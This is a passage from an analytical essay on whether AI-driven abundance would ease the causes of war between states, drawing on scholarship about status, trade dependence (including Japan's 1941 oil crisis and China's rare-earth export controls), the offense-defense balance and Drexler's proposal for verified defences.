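Two states can't both be first, and a boom that makes both a thousand times richer doesn't change which one is ahead. Drexler thinks abundance can ease the problem to some degree, because everyone can have a high standard of living even if large gaps in wealth remain. This gives a state near the bottom less reason to resent its position if it objects to being poor, but not if it objects to ranking below others.

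Rank is a little more divisible than this suggests, because states can seek it in different areas. One state may care most about its science and another about its football team. A contest over who leads a particular region is harder to settle, since each side wants the same position.

Wars over rank seem to be common. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow classified the motives behind 94 wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers. He counted 107 motives, because some wars had more than one. Standing, meaning a state's rank and the esteem that goes with it, accounted for 62 of them, or 58%. Security accounted for 19, revenge for 11, material interest for 8 and other motives for 7. If these counts are roughly right, material interest, the motive that abundance could most easily satisfy, makes up about one in thirteen of the motives for these wars.

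The exact figures are doubtful because motives are hard to tell apart. A government that fights to avoid looking weak may want esteem, or it may fear that looking weak will invite an attack. Leaders also give different reasons in parliament, to their allies and in their diaries, so any count depends heavily on how a scholar reads the record. If a third of the wars for standing, about 21, were really fought for security, standing and security would be almost level, at 41 and 40. Lebow's claim that standing matters more than fear is therefore fragile.

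His low figure for material interest is more robust. Even if he missed two-thirds of such cases, the true figure would be 24 of 107. However, his list leaves out wars between small states, where land or plunder may matter more.

Drexler concedes that abundance doesn't eliminate the desire for power over others. A can command B only to the extent that B loses the freedom to refuse, and no increase in production changes this. Two powerful states can resolve their own conflict over power by dividing the world into spheres of influence, but that doesn't resolve the conflict between each state and the people it rules.

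Drexler connects this problem to security among unequal actors. He asserts that defences can be stable even when one side has far more resources than the other, but defers the full argument. Even if he is right, strong defences would stop A from ruling B without making A want to any less. A would become a status quo power in Schweller's sense, but would be content to leave things alone only while the defences held.

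### Bargains between creeds

An ideology can use any amount of money, since there is always another convert to win or another temple to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss such wants in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different moral views could still reach a very good future. They argue that as people become enormously rich, they will spend most of their wealth on whichever of their wants levels off most slowly. That want might be altruistic, or it might be a desire to collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to oneself, or own more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival.

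A small model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a government's satisfaction is ln *c* + 0.1*g*, where *c* is its spending on comfort and *g* is its spending on spreading its creed, both in multiples of today's national wealth. The marginal value of spending on comfort is 1/*c*, while that of spending on the creed is always 0.1, so the government spends nothing on the creed until *c* reaches 10. Today it has 1 and spends it all on comfort. After a thousandfold boom, it spends 10 on comfort and 990 on the creed. A rival could not have detected this ambition from the government's budget before the boom.

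Still, parties with very different wants can often reach a bargain. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, most people hold common-sense moral views while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, each gets nearly everything it wants. Parties can also gain from trade because they value different places, differ in how soon they want the benefits, or disagree about how much risk to take. Sometimes one outcome can satisfy both parties. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might build one society with plenty of both.

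Trade does much less for parties whose wants are unlimited and very specific. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Annie and Bob, who agree that worship matters but worship different gods, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Although Annie and Bob seem to have more in common, either of them could probably strike a better bargain with Claudia, because nobody can worship two gods at once. Similarly, two governments that each want to lead the same region will find less to trade than one that wants to lead it and one that only wants to ship goods through it.

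Bargaining becomes harder after the boom. A party that still lacks ordinary comforts will give up a lot to get them, but once it has them, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, its remaining wants may be unlimited and so can't be met cheaply. In the small model, the government would trade away its whole missionary project today for a modest rise in comfort, and would want a great deal more for it later. (This is another reason to settle early, besides the winner's loss of any incentive to share.)

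Caring about something also exposes a party to threats. If Bob minds cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob pays her. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent AI could make contracts that nobody can break, which would remove one obstacle to trade. But they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, and they say they haven't looked into the problem closely.

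### Have richer states wanted less?

Gartzke (2007), in *The Capitalist Peace*, makes the best-known statistical case that prosperity makes states more peaceful. He argues that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states all reduce wars and militarized disputes. In the standard statistical tests, these factors also account for the peace that other scholars attribute to democracy.

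In Gartzke's account, development gives rich neighbours less reason to fight over land, but it also lets rich states afford to use force far from home, over matters such as another government's policies. *Producing Goods and Projecting Power* similarly predicts that states which depend less on territory will invest more in the ability to project power and then use it.

*Going the Distance* (Markowitz 2013) argues that states send forces abroad more often and farther away when doing so becomes cheaper or when they become richer. It tracks the international system as a whole from 1870 to 1936 and analyses every militarized dispute between states from 1870 to 2000. It reports that cost affects both how often and how far states send forces.

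These studies record what states did, which depends on their means as well as their ambitions. A poor government will stay at home whether or not it has worldwide ambitions. If it becomes rich and starts sending out fleets, the data will show a change in behaviour. It won't be clear whether wealth created the ambition or only paid for it, though the difference hardly matters to its neighbours.

American ambitions seem to have grown with opportunity. Victory over Germany and Japan allowed Roosevelt and Truman to promote American interests by turning both countries into liberal democracies. McDonald writes in *The Invisible Hand of Peace* that the American tendency to spread its own institutions grew stronger after the Soviet collapse left the United States the sole superpower. But the main change in 1991 was the loss of its chief rival, not a sudden increase in wealth, so the case is better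 evidence of how a state acts when it faces less opposition than of how it acts when it becomes richer.

Very rich individuals don't seem to run out of uses for money either. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as weak evidence that far greater wealth wouldn't make people much more generous. It is even weaker evidence about war, because billionaires may spend the rest on things that don't threaten anyone, such as yachts.

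None of this evidence covers anything close to a thousandfold boom. Average world income has risen only about fifteenfold in the past two centuries. The states that grew rich also acquired nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies, and it is hard to separate the effect of the weapons from that of the money. Most of them grew rich over several generations, so the people who inherited the wealth were rarely the ones who had lost a province. A fast enough AI boom could make a country a hundred times richer while the leaders who swore to recover a lost province were still in office.

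## Could abundance end the fear of being cut off from resources and trade?

If a country's factories and warships run on imported fuel, a supplier can cripple it by refusing to sell, so its government can fear for the country's survival even with no foreign army near the border. A security-seeking state may then decide to seize an oilfield, even though it doesn't want land or status and would have kept buying fuel if it trusted the seller. For such a state, self-sufficiency, or autarky, is a security aim, and in the past states without oil or ore often saw conquest as the only way to achieve it. AI abundance might let a state like this make at home what it once had to buy or take, so this is the fear that greater production has the best chance of removing.

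### When trade keeps the peace

Liberal theorists hold that trade makes war more expensive, because a state that attacks its customers loses their business. Realists answer that a state which depends on others is vulnerable to them, and may try to seize the resources and markets it needs. Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, finds considerable evidence for both views.

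The political scientist Dale Copeland proposed a way to reconcile them in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). His trade expectations theory holds that dependence on trade keeps a state peaceful while it expects the trade to continue and pushes it towards war when it expects to be cut off, so its present volume of trade matters less than its expectations.

Copeland explains dependence with an example, which he defended against three reviewers in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*. Two states, X and Y, each produce 100 units on their own. Trade raises Y's output to 110, but Y closes the industries that trade made unprofitable, so if X later stops trading, Y's output falls to 85. Liberals count only the 10 units Y gained from trade, and realists count only the 15 units it would then be below its starting point. Copeland adds the two, so Y's dependence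 is 25. X's output would rise to 107 with trade and fall to 95 if trade ended, so its dependence is 12.

Suppose a war to seize the supplies would leave Y with 95 on average, after allowing for the damage and the chance of defeat. If Y thinks there is a 90% chance that trade will continue, peace is worth 107.5 and war would be foolish. If Y puts the chance at 20%, peace is worth only 90. The break-even point is 40%. Y could therefore switch from peace to war because its forecast changed, even if its current trade with X stayed the same.

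Copeland finds that states' expectations of future trade can be either worse or better than their current trade would suggest. Germany traded heavily in the years before 1914 but expected other countries to shut it out. The Soviet Union traded little with the United States in 1972 but expected to trade more, which helped relations until disputes in Congress undermined that expectation.

Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that Y wouldn't stay at 85, because it could reopen its old industries and climb back to 100. Copeland replies that Y's rivals would keep growing in the meantime. If they reached 115, 120 and 130 while Y was recovering, Y would be back at 100 but much weaker than its rivals.

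A state that fears being cut off may also provoke a cut-off. If it sends warships to guard its supply routes, its trading partner may take alarm and restrict sales, which confirms the original fear. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral. It works like the arms race between A and B, except that the states also use tariffs and export licences against each other.

To test the theory, Copeland examined forty periods of great-power crisis or war between 1790 and 1991. He judges that trade expectations explain state behaviour at least partly in 65% of them, the realist view in 28% and the liberal view in 7%. The 7% figure is the weakest because, as Benjamin Fordham points out in the same roundtable, the sample covers only crises and wars and the years leading up to them. It leaves out long stretches of peace between trading partners, such as Britain and the United States after their Venezuelan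 dispute of 1895–96, where the liberal argument would do best.

### Japan runs out of oil

Copeland's most detailed case is Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a US Army War College study, reports that Japan imported 90% of its oil, with 75–80% of those imports coming from the United States. America pumped 63% of the world's oil in 1940. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, pumped only 3%, but they were the one other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs. Japanese consumption rose from about 21 million barrels a year in 1931 to over 32 million in 1941, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security forum.

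Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. The United States responded by gradually tightening trade restrictions. It withdrew from its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940, banned sales of high-octane aviation fuel and certain grades of scrap iron that July, and extended the ban to all scrap iron in September, the month Japan allied itself with Germany and Italy. Early in 1941 it also restricted copper, for which Japan relied on America for 80% of its requirements. It still allowed sales of ordinary oil. A State Department document attributes this partly to public dislike of sanctions and partly to other oil producers' refusal to join an embargo without an American guarantee of military help.

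In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, within reach of the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Japan now needed a licence to buy American goods and a permit to release the dollars to pay for them. Record argues that Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, since he had predicted that a complete cutoff would drive Japan to attack the Indies. But State and Treasury officials refused every application, and when Roosevelt learned of this in August, he let it stand. Lehmann (2009) concludes instead that the embargo was purposeful and that American policy had helped to create Japan's oil dependence.

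After Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade. Its oil stocks would last 18–24 months at normal consumption, and much less if it fought a major campaign. On September 6 Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the National Planning Board, told a conference before the emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilian use. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, said the armed forces would run out of oil in two years. These estimates differed widely, but they all implied that Japan had to fight soon if it was going to fight at all.

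Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that standard models of war predict that a rising state will avoid fighting, because its power will grow if it waits. Germany and Japan fought anyway. The embargo suggests one reason. If a state's growth depends on foreign oil, its suppliers may be able to stop its rise whenever they choose.

The United States would restore trade only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and withdrew from Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared that they would have to give up Manchuria next, and that one concession would lead to others. Few of them expected to win a long war against a country with ten times their industry. They chose to take the Indies, Malaya and the Philippines, and Record describes Pearl Harbor as a flanking raid in support of that conquest.

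### Fear that looks like greed

A state's military control of an oil field looks the same whether the state wants wealth or fears running out of oil. So historians can agree on nearly every event of 1941 and still disagree about whether Japan was greedy or security-seeking.

Record calls Japanese aggression in East Asia the root cause of the war. The embargo was a response to the invasion of China and the move into Indochina, so Japan had brought on the danger it claimed to be escaping. Yet he also writes that Japan built its empire largely to end its dependence on the United States. The conquests moved that goal further away, like Balfour's gateways to India, because the war in China burned so much fuel that Japan needed American oil more than before. Penn State's course notes, *The Prize, Chapter 16 Overview*, describe a government preparing for an embargo by building up its own industry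 while still buying American gasoline.

Richard Maass, the third reviewer, thinks Copeland overstates Japan's defensive motives. Japan's leaders had wanted to dominate Manchuria for half a century before 1941, and the talks with Washington failed because Japan wouldn't promise not to attack Russia. Maass doubts that anyone can separate a worry about decline from a desire to rise. Fordham adds that assassinations had helped select leaders who thought great-power status was worth a war they would probably lose.

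One way to tell whether a state is greedy or seeking security is to ask what it would do if its supplies were safe. Japan's refusal of America's offer to renew trade doesn't settle the question, because a security seeker might also have refused. The offer was a promise from the government that had just cut Japan off, in exchange for territory that Japan could not easily recover. Copeland's own explanation of why Roosevelt kept the embargo is better evidence: if the oil had flowed again, Japan would have used it to attack the Soviet Union while Hitler was attacking from the west. If this is right, secure oil would have prevented the war that happened but made another one possible. Japan in 1941 is best classed as both greedy and insecure, and even a domestic fuel supply a thousand times as large as its imports would have removed only the insecurity.

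### Making it at home

A state fears being cut off when its stocks would run out before it could replace the supply. Suppose a country holds eighteen months' worth of some critical material and needs five years to build factories for a substitute. An embargo would then mean three and a half years of shortage, and its generals will want to go to war before the stocks run out. If AI and robots cut the construction time to one year, the stocks would last until the factories were finished, and the country wouldn't need to trust the seller or take its territory.

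Chemists can already make liquid fuel from coal, or from hydrogen and carbon dioxide, but this takes a lot of energy. If machines could build solar farms cheaply enough, many countries without oil could make their own fuel. AI might also design materials that don't need a rare ingredient, or let a small country run factories that today need a large skilled workforce. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine states that automate mining, manufacturing and farming, get cheap solar power, and come to rely less on trade. This is one step in their story about how AI could lead to a catastrophic war, not a forecast.

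Recycling would help less in a boom than in ordinary times. Suppose motors last ten years and recyclers recover all their metal. If demand for motors grows by 3% a year, old motors can supply 74% of the metal for new ones. If demand grows by 30% a year, they can supply only 7%, because the motors wearing out were made when demand was much smaller.

The same difficulty affects other inputs. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to speed up economic growth dramatically only if it overcomes physical resource constraints. So a government can't count on abundance to end its dependence on a scarce mineral if creating that abundance requires huge amounts of it. Some countries may get past the constraint because they already control the supply, while others still need permission to buy.

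### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are seventeen metallic elements used in electric cars, wind turbines, phones and weapons. They aren't necessarily scarce in the ground, but extracting and processing them takes specialised technology. China does most of the refining, with estimates of its share ranging from about 70% (Exame, *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA na disputa*, 2026) to over 90% (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). Even the lower figure exceeds America's share of world oil production in 1940.

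In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for President Biden's tighter limits on sales of chip technology to China. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the powerful magnets in electric vehicles and missiles.

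In October 2025 China greatly expanded its export controls, adding five more elements (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), some processing technology and equipment, and some battery and graphite materials. Its rules also applied for the first time to goods that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift compares this to long-standing US controls on semiconductors.

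Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month, and in November China suspended the October measures for a year. In return, Exame reports, Washington held off some tariffs, including an extra 100% on Chinese goods. China also agreed to issue general licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

When the one-year pause was due to end in November 2026, China extended it by only two months, to January 10, 2027. *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says that the commerce ministry's short statement gave no other details. The ministry later extended the suspension of its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to January 27. Global Rift reports that the April 2025 licensing rules for seven elements remain in force. VOA quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund,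 a research organisation in Washington, who stresses that China has also kept its separate ban on exports to American military users. The day after the ministry announced the second extension, the United States announced plans for a new 20% tariff on China, and China replied that it reserved the right to respond.

These events look much more like the early stages of a trade-security spiral than like Japan's last months of peace. China needs advanced chip technology from the United States, which needs processed minerals from China, and each has shown that it will use its advantage. An American official who plans a missile programme has to think about the supply of terbium in 2030, and he can infer very little about that from a truce that lasts until January. So it is unsurprising that American officials urge other countries to diversify their suppliers, whatever Beijing does next.

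Abundance could plausibly remove the fear of losing access to rare earths too, because the shortage is mainly of refineries and expertise. AI might help engineers outside China reinvent the processing methods and build the plants. But the export controls that China announced in October 2025 also covered some of those methods and the equipment, so a supplier can slow its customers' efforts to become independent. A supplier that expects its customers to need nothing from it in five years also has a reason to use its leverage now.

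### Dependence on foreign AI

A country could free itself from imported oil and metals and come to depend on imported AI instead. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a growing division between countries that can develop or host advanced AI and those that mostly import models and cloud services. Governments can restrict access to cloud computing, as well as exports of advanced processors and the machines that make them. Even where a similar chip exists, switching to it may mean rewriting software and retraining engineers.

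The same work warns against talk of American "supremacy", since the United States relies heavily on Asia to manufacture its chips. It calls the result "asymmetric interdependence, not complete autonomy". In Copeland's terms, every state is a Y on which some other state depends. An essay from the research organisation RAND, *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that rapid advances in AI will frustrate states' ambitions for strategic autonomy.

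This dependence could be more frightening than Japan's because nobody can store a service. Japan had many months of oil in its tanks when the embargo began. A country whose hospitals, power grid and army rely on a model that runs in another country's data centres has no reserve and could lose access within minutes. It could keep its own copy of an openly published model, but would still need enough chips to run it.

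A cut-off would also leave a state further behind its rivals in a boom. Suppose two economies start out equal, but Y loses access to advanced AI and grows by 3% a year, while X keeps it and grows by 30%. After five years, X's economy will be 3.2 times the size of Y's. Even if Y's citizens are better fed than ever, its government may conclude that it will soon be at X's mercy. Copeland's reply to Shea applies more strongly here than it did to Japan.

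### The restraint that trade supplied

If abundance did make every country self-sufficient, it would remove a reason for peace as well as a reason for war. Copeland's numbers can show both effects. Suppose that home production cuts both Y's gain from trade and its loss from a cut-off to 2 units. Suppose also that Y could take a neighbour's province worth 8 units to it after the cost of the fighting, but that X would then stop trading with Y. A war to seize supplies still leaves Y with 95 units.

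| Y's position | Trade continues | X cuts Y off | Y fights for supplies | Y takes the province and loses its trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on trade | 110 | 85 | 95 | 93 |
| Nearly self-sufficient | 102 | 98 | 95 | 106 |

Dependent Y has a reason to fight for supplies if it expects X to cut it off, because fighting leaves it with 95 and accepting the cut-off leaves it with 85. Once Y is nearly self-sufficient, it would rather accept the cut-off, so a Y that wants only security has no reason to attack for supplies. Self-sufficiency gives a greedy Y a reason to attack, however. Taking the province would have left it 17 units worse off while it depended on trade and expected the trade to last, but now leaves it 4 units better off.

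A state that fills its warehouses and builds its own fuel plants may only be protecting itself from an embargo, but it also becomes harder to deter with one. Its neighbours can't tell whether it is preparing to defend itself or to attack, just as B couldn't tell A's reserve divisions from an invasion force. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, each country comes to treat its relations with others as expendable and to expect the same treatment in return, so military preparations grow on all sides.

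It is uncertain how much trade would shrink. *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order*, an online post from January 2026, argues that if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) made one nation overwhelmingly productive, other countries would lose their comparative advantages and much of the benefit of trade. But comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so a country that is worse at making everything can still gain by specialising in whatever it is least bad at, and its more productive partner can gain too. Trade would dwindle only where the gains no longer covered the cost of shipping or the risk of relying on another country. Governments may give that risk a lot of weight, though, and Critch and Tsimerman imagine some choosing self-sufficiency even where trade would be more efficient.

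It is also hard to estimate how many wars trade now prevents. Fordham's objection to Copeland's sample applies here too, because a list of crises and wars can't include the attacks that governments decided against for fear of losing a good customer.

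## Why would a rich state still fear attack?

A country that makes its own fuel, metals and chips has little to fear from an embargo, but a neighbour might still invade it. The danger depends on how the two countries' forces compare, whether land is easier to take than to hold, and what the neighbour would do with an advantage. Wealth affects all of this only indirectly, by paying for armies, and the neighbour may be getting richer too.

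### Two hundred times richer and outgunned

Suppose that states A and B each have an economy of 100 units and spend 2% of it on their armed forces. AI then makes A's economy 1,000 times larger and B's 200 times larger. If both still spend 2%, A's military budget grows from 2 units to 2,000 and B's from 2 to 400. B's people are 200 times richer, but A now spends five times as much as B on its armed forces.

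B could match A's 2,000 units by spending 10% of its income, and its people would still have over 180 times as much to live on as they have today. But A could just as easily raise its own share to 10% and would again have a five-to-one advantage. Even if B made no mistakes, it would end up at a fifth of A's size if both economies doubled every year during the boom and B started two years and four months late.

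B's generals have good reason to worry about odds of five to one, but it is hard to say whether such odds are enough to conquer B. Soldiers often say that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, but Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, treat this as a rule of thumb about the forces at one point on the front, not about whole armies. Suppose each side has ten divisions on a front of ten sectors. A defender who has to guard every sector puts one division in each, while the attacker can put three into each of three sectors. The attacker then has odds of three to one in those sectors without having a larger army. The rule also has critics, whom Mearsheimer tried to answer in 1989.

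Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If state B has deployed 400 units, state A needs 1,200 to win at a ratio of 3, which it has, but 3,200 at a ratio of 8, which it doesn't. They wrote partly to answer critics who complained that scholars had no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. Governments have misjudged the balance. Many historians think the European powers failed to foresee the trench warfare of the First World War because they didn't see how much machine guns and barbed wire had helped the defender.

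### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables, the offense-defense balance and whether a state can tell its neighbour's defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade another country, but a tank can be used either to repel an invasion or to lead one. Together the two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
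|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The most dangerous world. States that want only safety need forces that threaten others, and it pays to strike first. | Arms still alarm the neighbours, but modest forces are enough, so all may be safe. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Defence is expensive, but a state can show restraint by what it buys, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. | The most stable world. States can protect themselves cheaply without frightening anyone. |

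Neither variable measures wealth. A boom could move the world from one box to another, in either direction, by changing the weapons that states use.

Jervis also stresses how much a state would lose by trusting a rival that then cheated. A state that couldn't survive being cheated can't wait to see what its rival does, and has to react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, so it could ignore small upheavals on the Continent and still have time to stop an aggressor once his plans were clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would already be in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs, which Britain rejected.

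A fast boom would give every state less time to react. B might be far richer than Victorian Britain and still be in Austria's position, because a delay of just over two years could leave it facing odds of five to one.

### Can everyone be safe at once?

Offensive realists think security is scarce by nature. In their view, a state is safe when it is stronger than its rivals, and two rivals can't each be stronger than the other. Jervis and Glaser think all states that want security can have it if conditions are right.

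Simple arithmetic supports Jervis and Glaser up to a point. If an attacker needs *r* times the defender's forces to win, two states are both safe as long as each has less than *r* times the other's forces. When *r* is 3, A's 2,000 units are enough to defeat B's 400, and B would need about 667 to be safe. When *r* is 6, both states are safe with these forces. Coalitions make safety harder to achieve. Each of ten equal states is safe from any one of the others if *r* is above 1, but from the other nine together only if *r* is above 9.

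Fear of attack also depends on how much safety each government demands. If A and B each insist on having twice the other's forces, no distribution of forces can satisfy them both, even if neither wants to attack. Jervis observes that states differ in how much they will give up for extra security, and that those which value it above all else react to minor threats and want a lot of arms. Wealth might make this worse. If people spend a growing share of their income on avoiding disaster as they get richer, they may be reluctant to start wars, but they may also want a very large margin of safety, which their neighbours would see as a very large army.

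Some scholars doubt that the theory can be applied. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether there is a meaningful offense-defense balance that affects how likely and how severe war is. He notes that defensive realists think it may be possible to infer a state's intentions from the forces it chooses, while offensive realists think the incentives aggressors face make this impossible.

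### What happens when both sides build more

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the offense-defense balance depends partly on how much both sides spend, even if they spend equally. Most writers treat it as a fixed property of an era's weapons. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest model of an invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its army evenly along the front. The attacker attacks as many places as it can, with as much force as will fit in each.

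The worked case has ten places to attack, each with room for at most one unit of force per side, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. The table shows how much of A's army gets past B's line. The last column applies the same formula with A five times stronger.

| B's army | Gets through if A's army is equal | Gets through if A's army is five times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
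| 2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Larger armies help the attacker at first, because the defender's line still has thin places. Later they help the defender, who has enough troops to leave no gaps. With 5 units, B has half a unit in every place. Beating half a unit takes a full unit, the most that fits in one place, so A's larger numbers no longer help. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany attacked through Belgium in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

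This is the best reason to think that abundance itself could make B safe. If B's army grows 200-fold, it may become large enough to leave no gaps in its defense, and then it matters much less that A's army is five times larger. But the model covers only one round of fighting, and a much richer state could attack repeatedly. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that extra rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they haven't studied the question in depth.

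The same thing happens in their model of cyberattacks, in which both sides search a program for unknown flaws. If there are ten flaws and each side finds five at random, the attacker finds, on average, 2.5 that the defender missed. If each side finds nine, that average falls to 0.9. A defender who finds all ten is safe.

More missiles get through as an attack grows, even if the defender adds interceptors to match. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each missile and interceptors work 90% of the time. On average, one missile gets through if ten arrive, and 200 get through if 2,000 arrive. Enough interceptors might in theory form a wall around the target, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this would work because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think drones that can hover and coordinate have a better chance, though this is far from certain. Robotics and AI would make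 it much cheaper to build drones and find software flaws, so they expect these effects of scale to matter more in future.

Even if defence eventually gains a large advantage, the transition could be bad. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, since a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worse when attack has a large advantage, because war is likely, but such wars tend to be short and less destructive. They do worst in between, when they must arm heavily to deter each other and any wars are large. A world moving from easy conquest to strong defence would pass through that middle stage.

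### Drexler's verified defences

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler proposes dealing with unequal growth by changing what a state's extra wealth can buy. He argues that advanced AI will let states design, build and deploy complicated systems quickly and in huge numbers. Rivals could then agree to build very large defensive forces, keep few offensive ones, and check that the other side is doing the same.

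He thinks the term "defense-dominant technologies" is misleading because it implies that both sides deploy about as much for attack as for defence. Poor defensive weapons can work well in large enough numbers. Interceptors that each hit only one time in ten would stop more than 99% of missiles if a state fired fifty at each one, provided the interceptors didn't collide, which is the problem that worries Garfinkel and Dafoe.

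To let rivals check each other's weapons, Drexler relies on "structured transparency", inspection that reveals agreed facts about a weapon, such as its limits, and hides everything else. He claims this could move rivals from the most dangerous of Jervis's worlds to the most stable, because AI would strengthen defence and make it easier to recognise.

Two states with unequal wealth might both be secure if the richer one limits its offensive forces. Suppose A is five times richer than B but keeps only 100 units of offensive forces and spends the rest of its military budget on defences that can't be used for conquest. If B has 360 units of defences and an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, A would need 1,080 units of offensive forces to invade.

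A could break the agreement. Suppose it starts to build 150 units of offensive forces a month, while B can build only 30 units of defences. If B doesn't notice, A can invade after six and a half months. If B notices at once and builds as fast as it can, A needs about sixteen months. B can't stay safe indefinitely, because A builds five times as fast and needs only three times B's forces to invade. If an attacker needed odds of more than five to one, A would never reach them. Inspection can give a weaker state time, which it could use to find allies, but that state is safe in the long run only if the offense-defense balance exceeds the gap in wealth.

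Drexler doesn't expect governments to adopt this plan soon. He proposes that they keep competing for now while preparing detailed plans for mutual defence, then switch once the uncertainties of the race become frightening enough. In his scenario, experts from rival countries prepare for the switch through private talks. Military establishments then build the new defences, and early steps that each side can verify make the later ones easier.

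One side might still refuse out of ignorance, habit or distrust. Drexler's remedy is "coercive cooperation", which means pressing a rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, which is a promise to punish, and a warning, which describes what will happen anyway. State A could warn state B that an uncontrolled arms race may destroy them both, and B would not have to wonder whether A would follow through. Drexler also welcomes the same pressure from B on A.

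### Where the plan could fail

The safest part of Drexler's plan, the overwhelming deployment of verified defences, comes last. He expects AI to deliver provably secure software first, then better inspection, then enormous productive capacity. Factories that could build the defences will therefore exist before the defences do, and they could build offensive weapons instead. A state that thinks it is losing the race might attack before the defences are in place. Drexler expects preparation to let governments switch to his plan before a crisis, but they would have to choose when to switch while still unsure who was ahead.

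Drexler is also too quick to interpret a refusal. He says that if B rejects mutual security even though it understands that the plan is feasible, this signals possible hostile intent, and A's military preparations are a natural response. B might refuse because it is greedy, but it might also believe that the finished system would work and fear what A could do during the two years needed to build it. If A then arms, B's fear looks justified, and the plan has started the spiral it was meant to prevent.

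Inspection would also be difficult. In a paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses of AI look nearly the same and run through the whole economy, so a government can hide military uses behind civilian ones. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would also learn industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Drexler hopes that structured transparency will solve this problem. Vaynman and Volpe more modestly propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware.

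Even perfect inspection wouldn't settle which forces count as defensive. No matter how closely inspectors had examined the Royal Navy before 1914, Germany would still have had reason to fear for its trade and colonies.

A missile shield makes the same problem more acute. A shield can't be used to invade anybody, but if A has a perfect one and B has none, B can no longer threaten to retaliate and A can attack with its other weapons. Jervis argues more generally that when superior power makes a state invulnerable, others have little they can threaten in order to restrain it. To stay safe, B would need its own shield at the same time as A, and enough conventional defences to replace the deterrent it would lose.

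### What nuclear weapons already do

Nuclear weapons already protect some states, whatever their share of the world's wealth. The political scientist James Fearon, in another of the five papers by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI is unlikely to remove this protection. His main example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today its neighbours and the United States can't safely invade it, however much richer they become.

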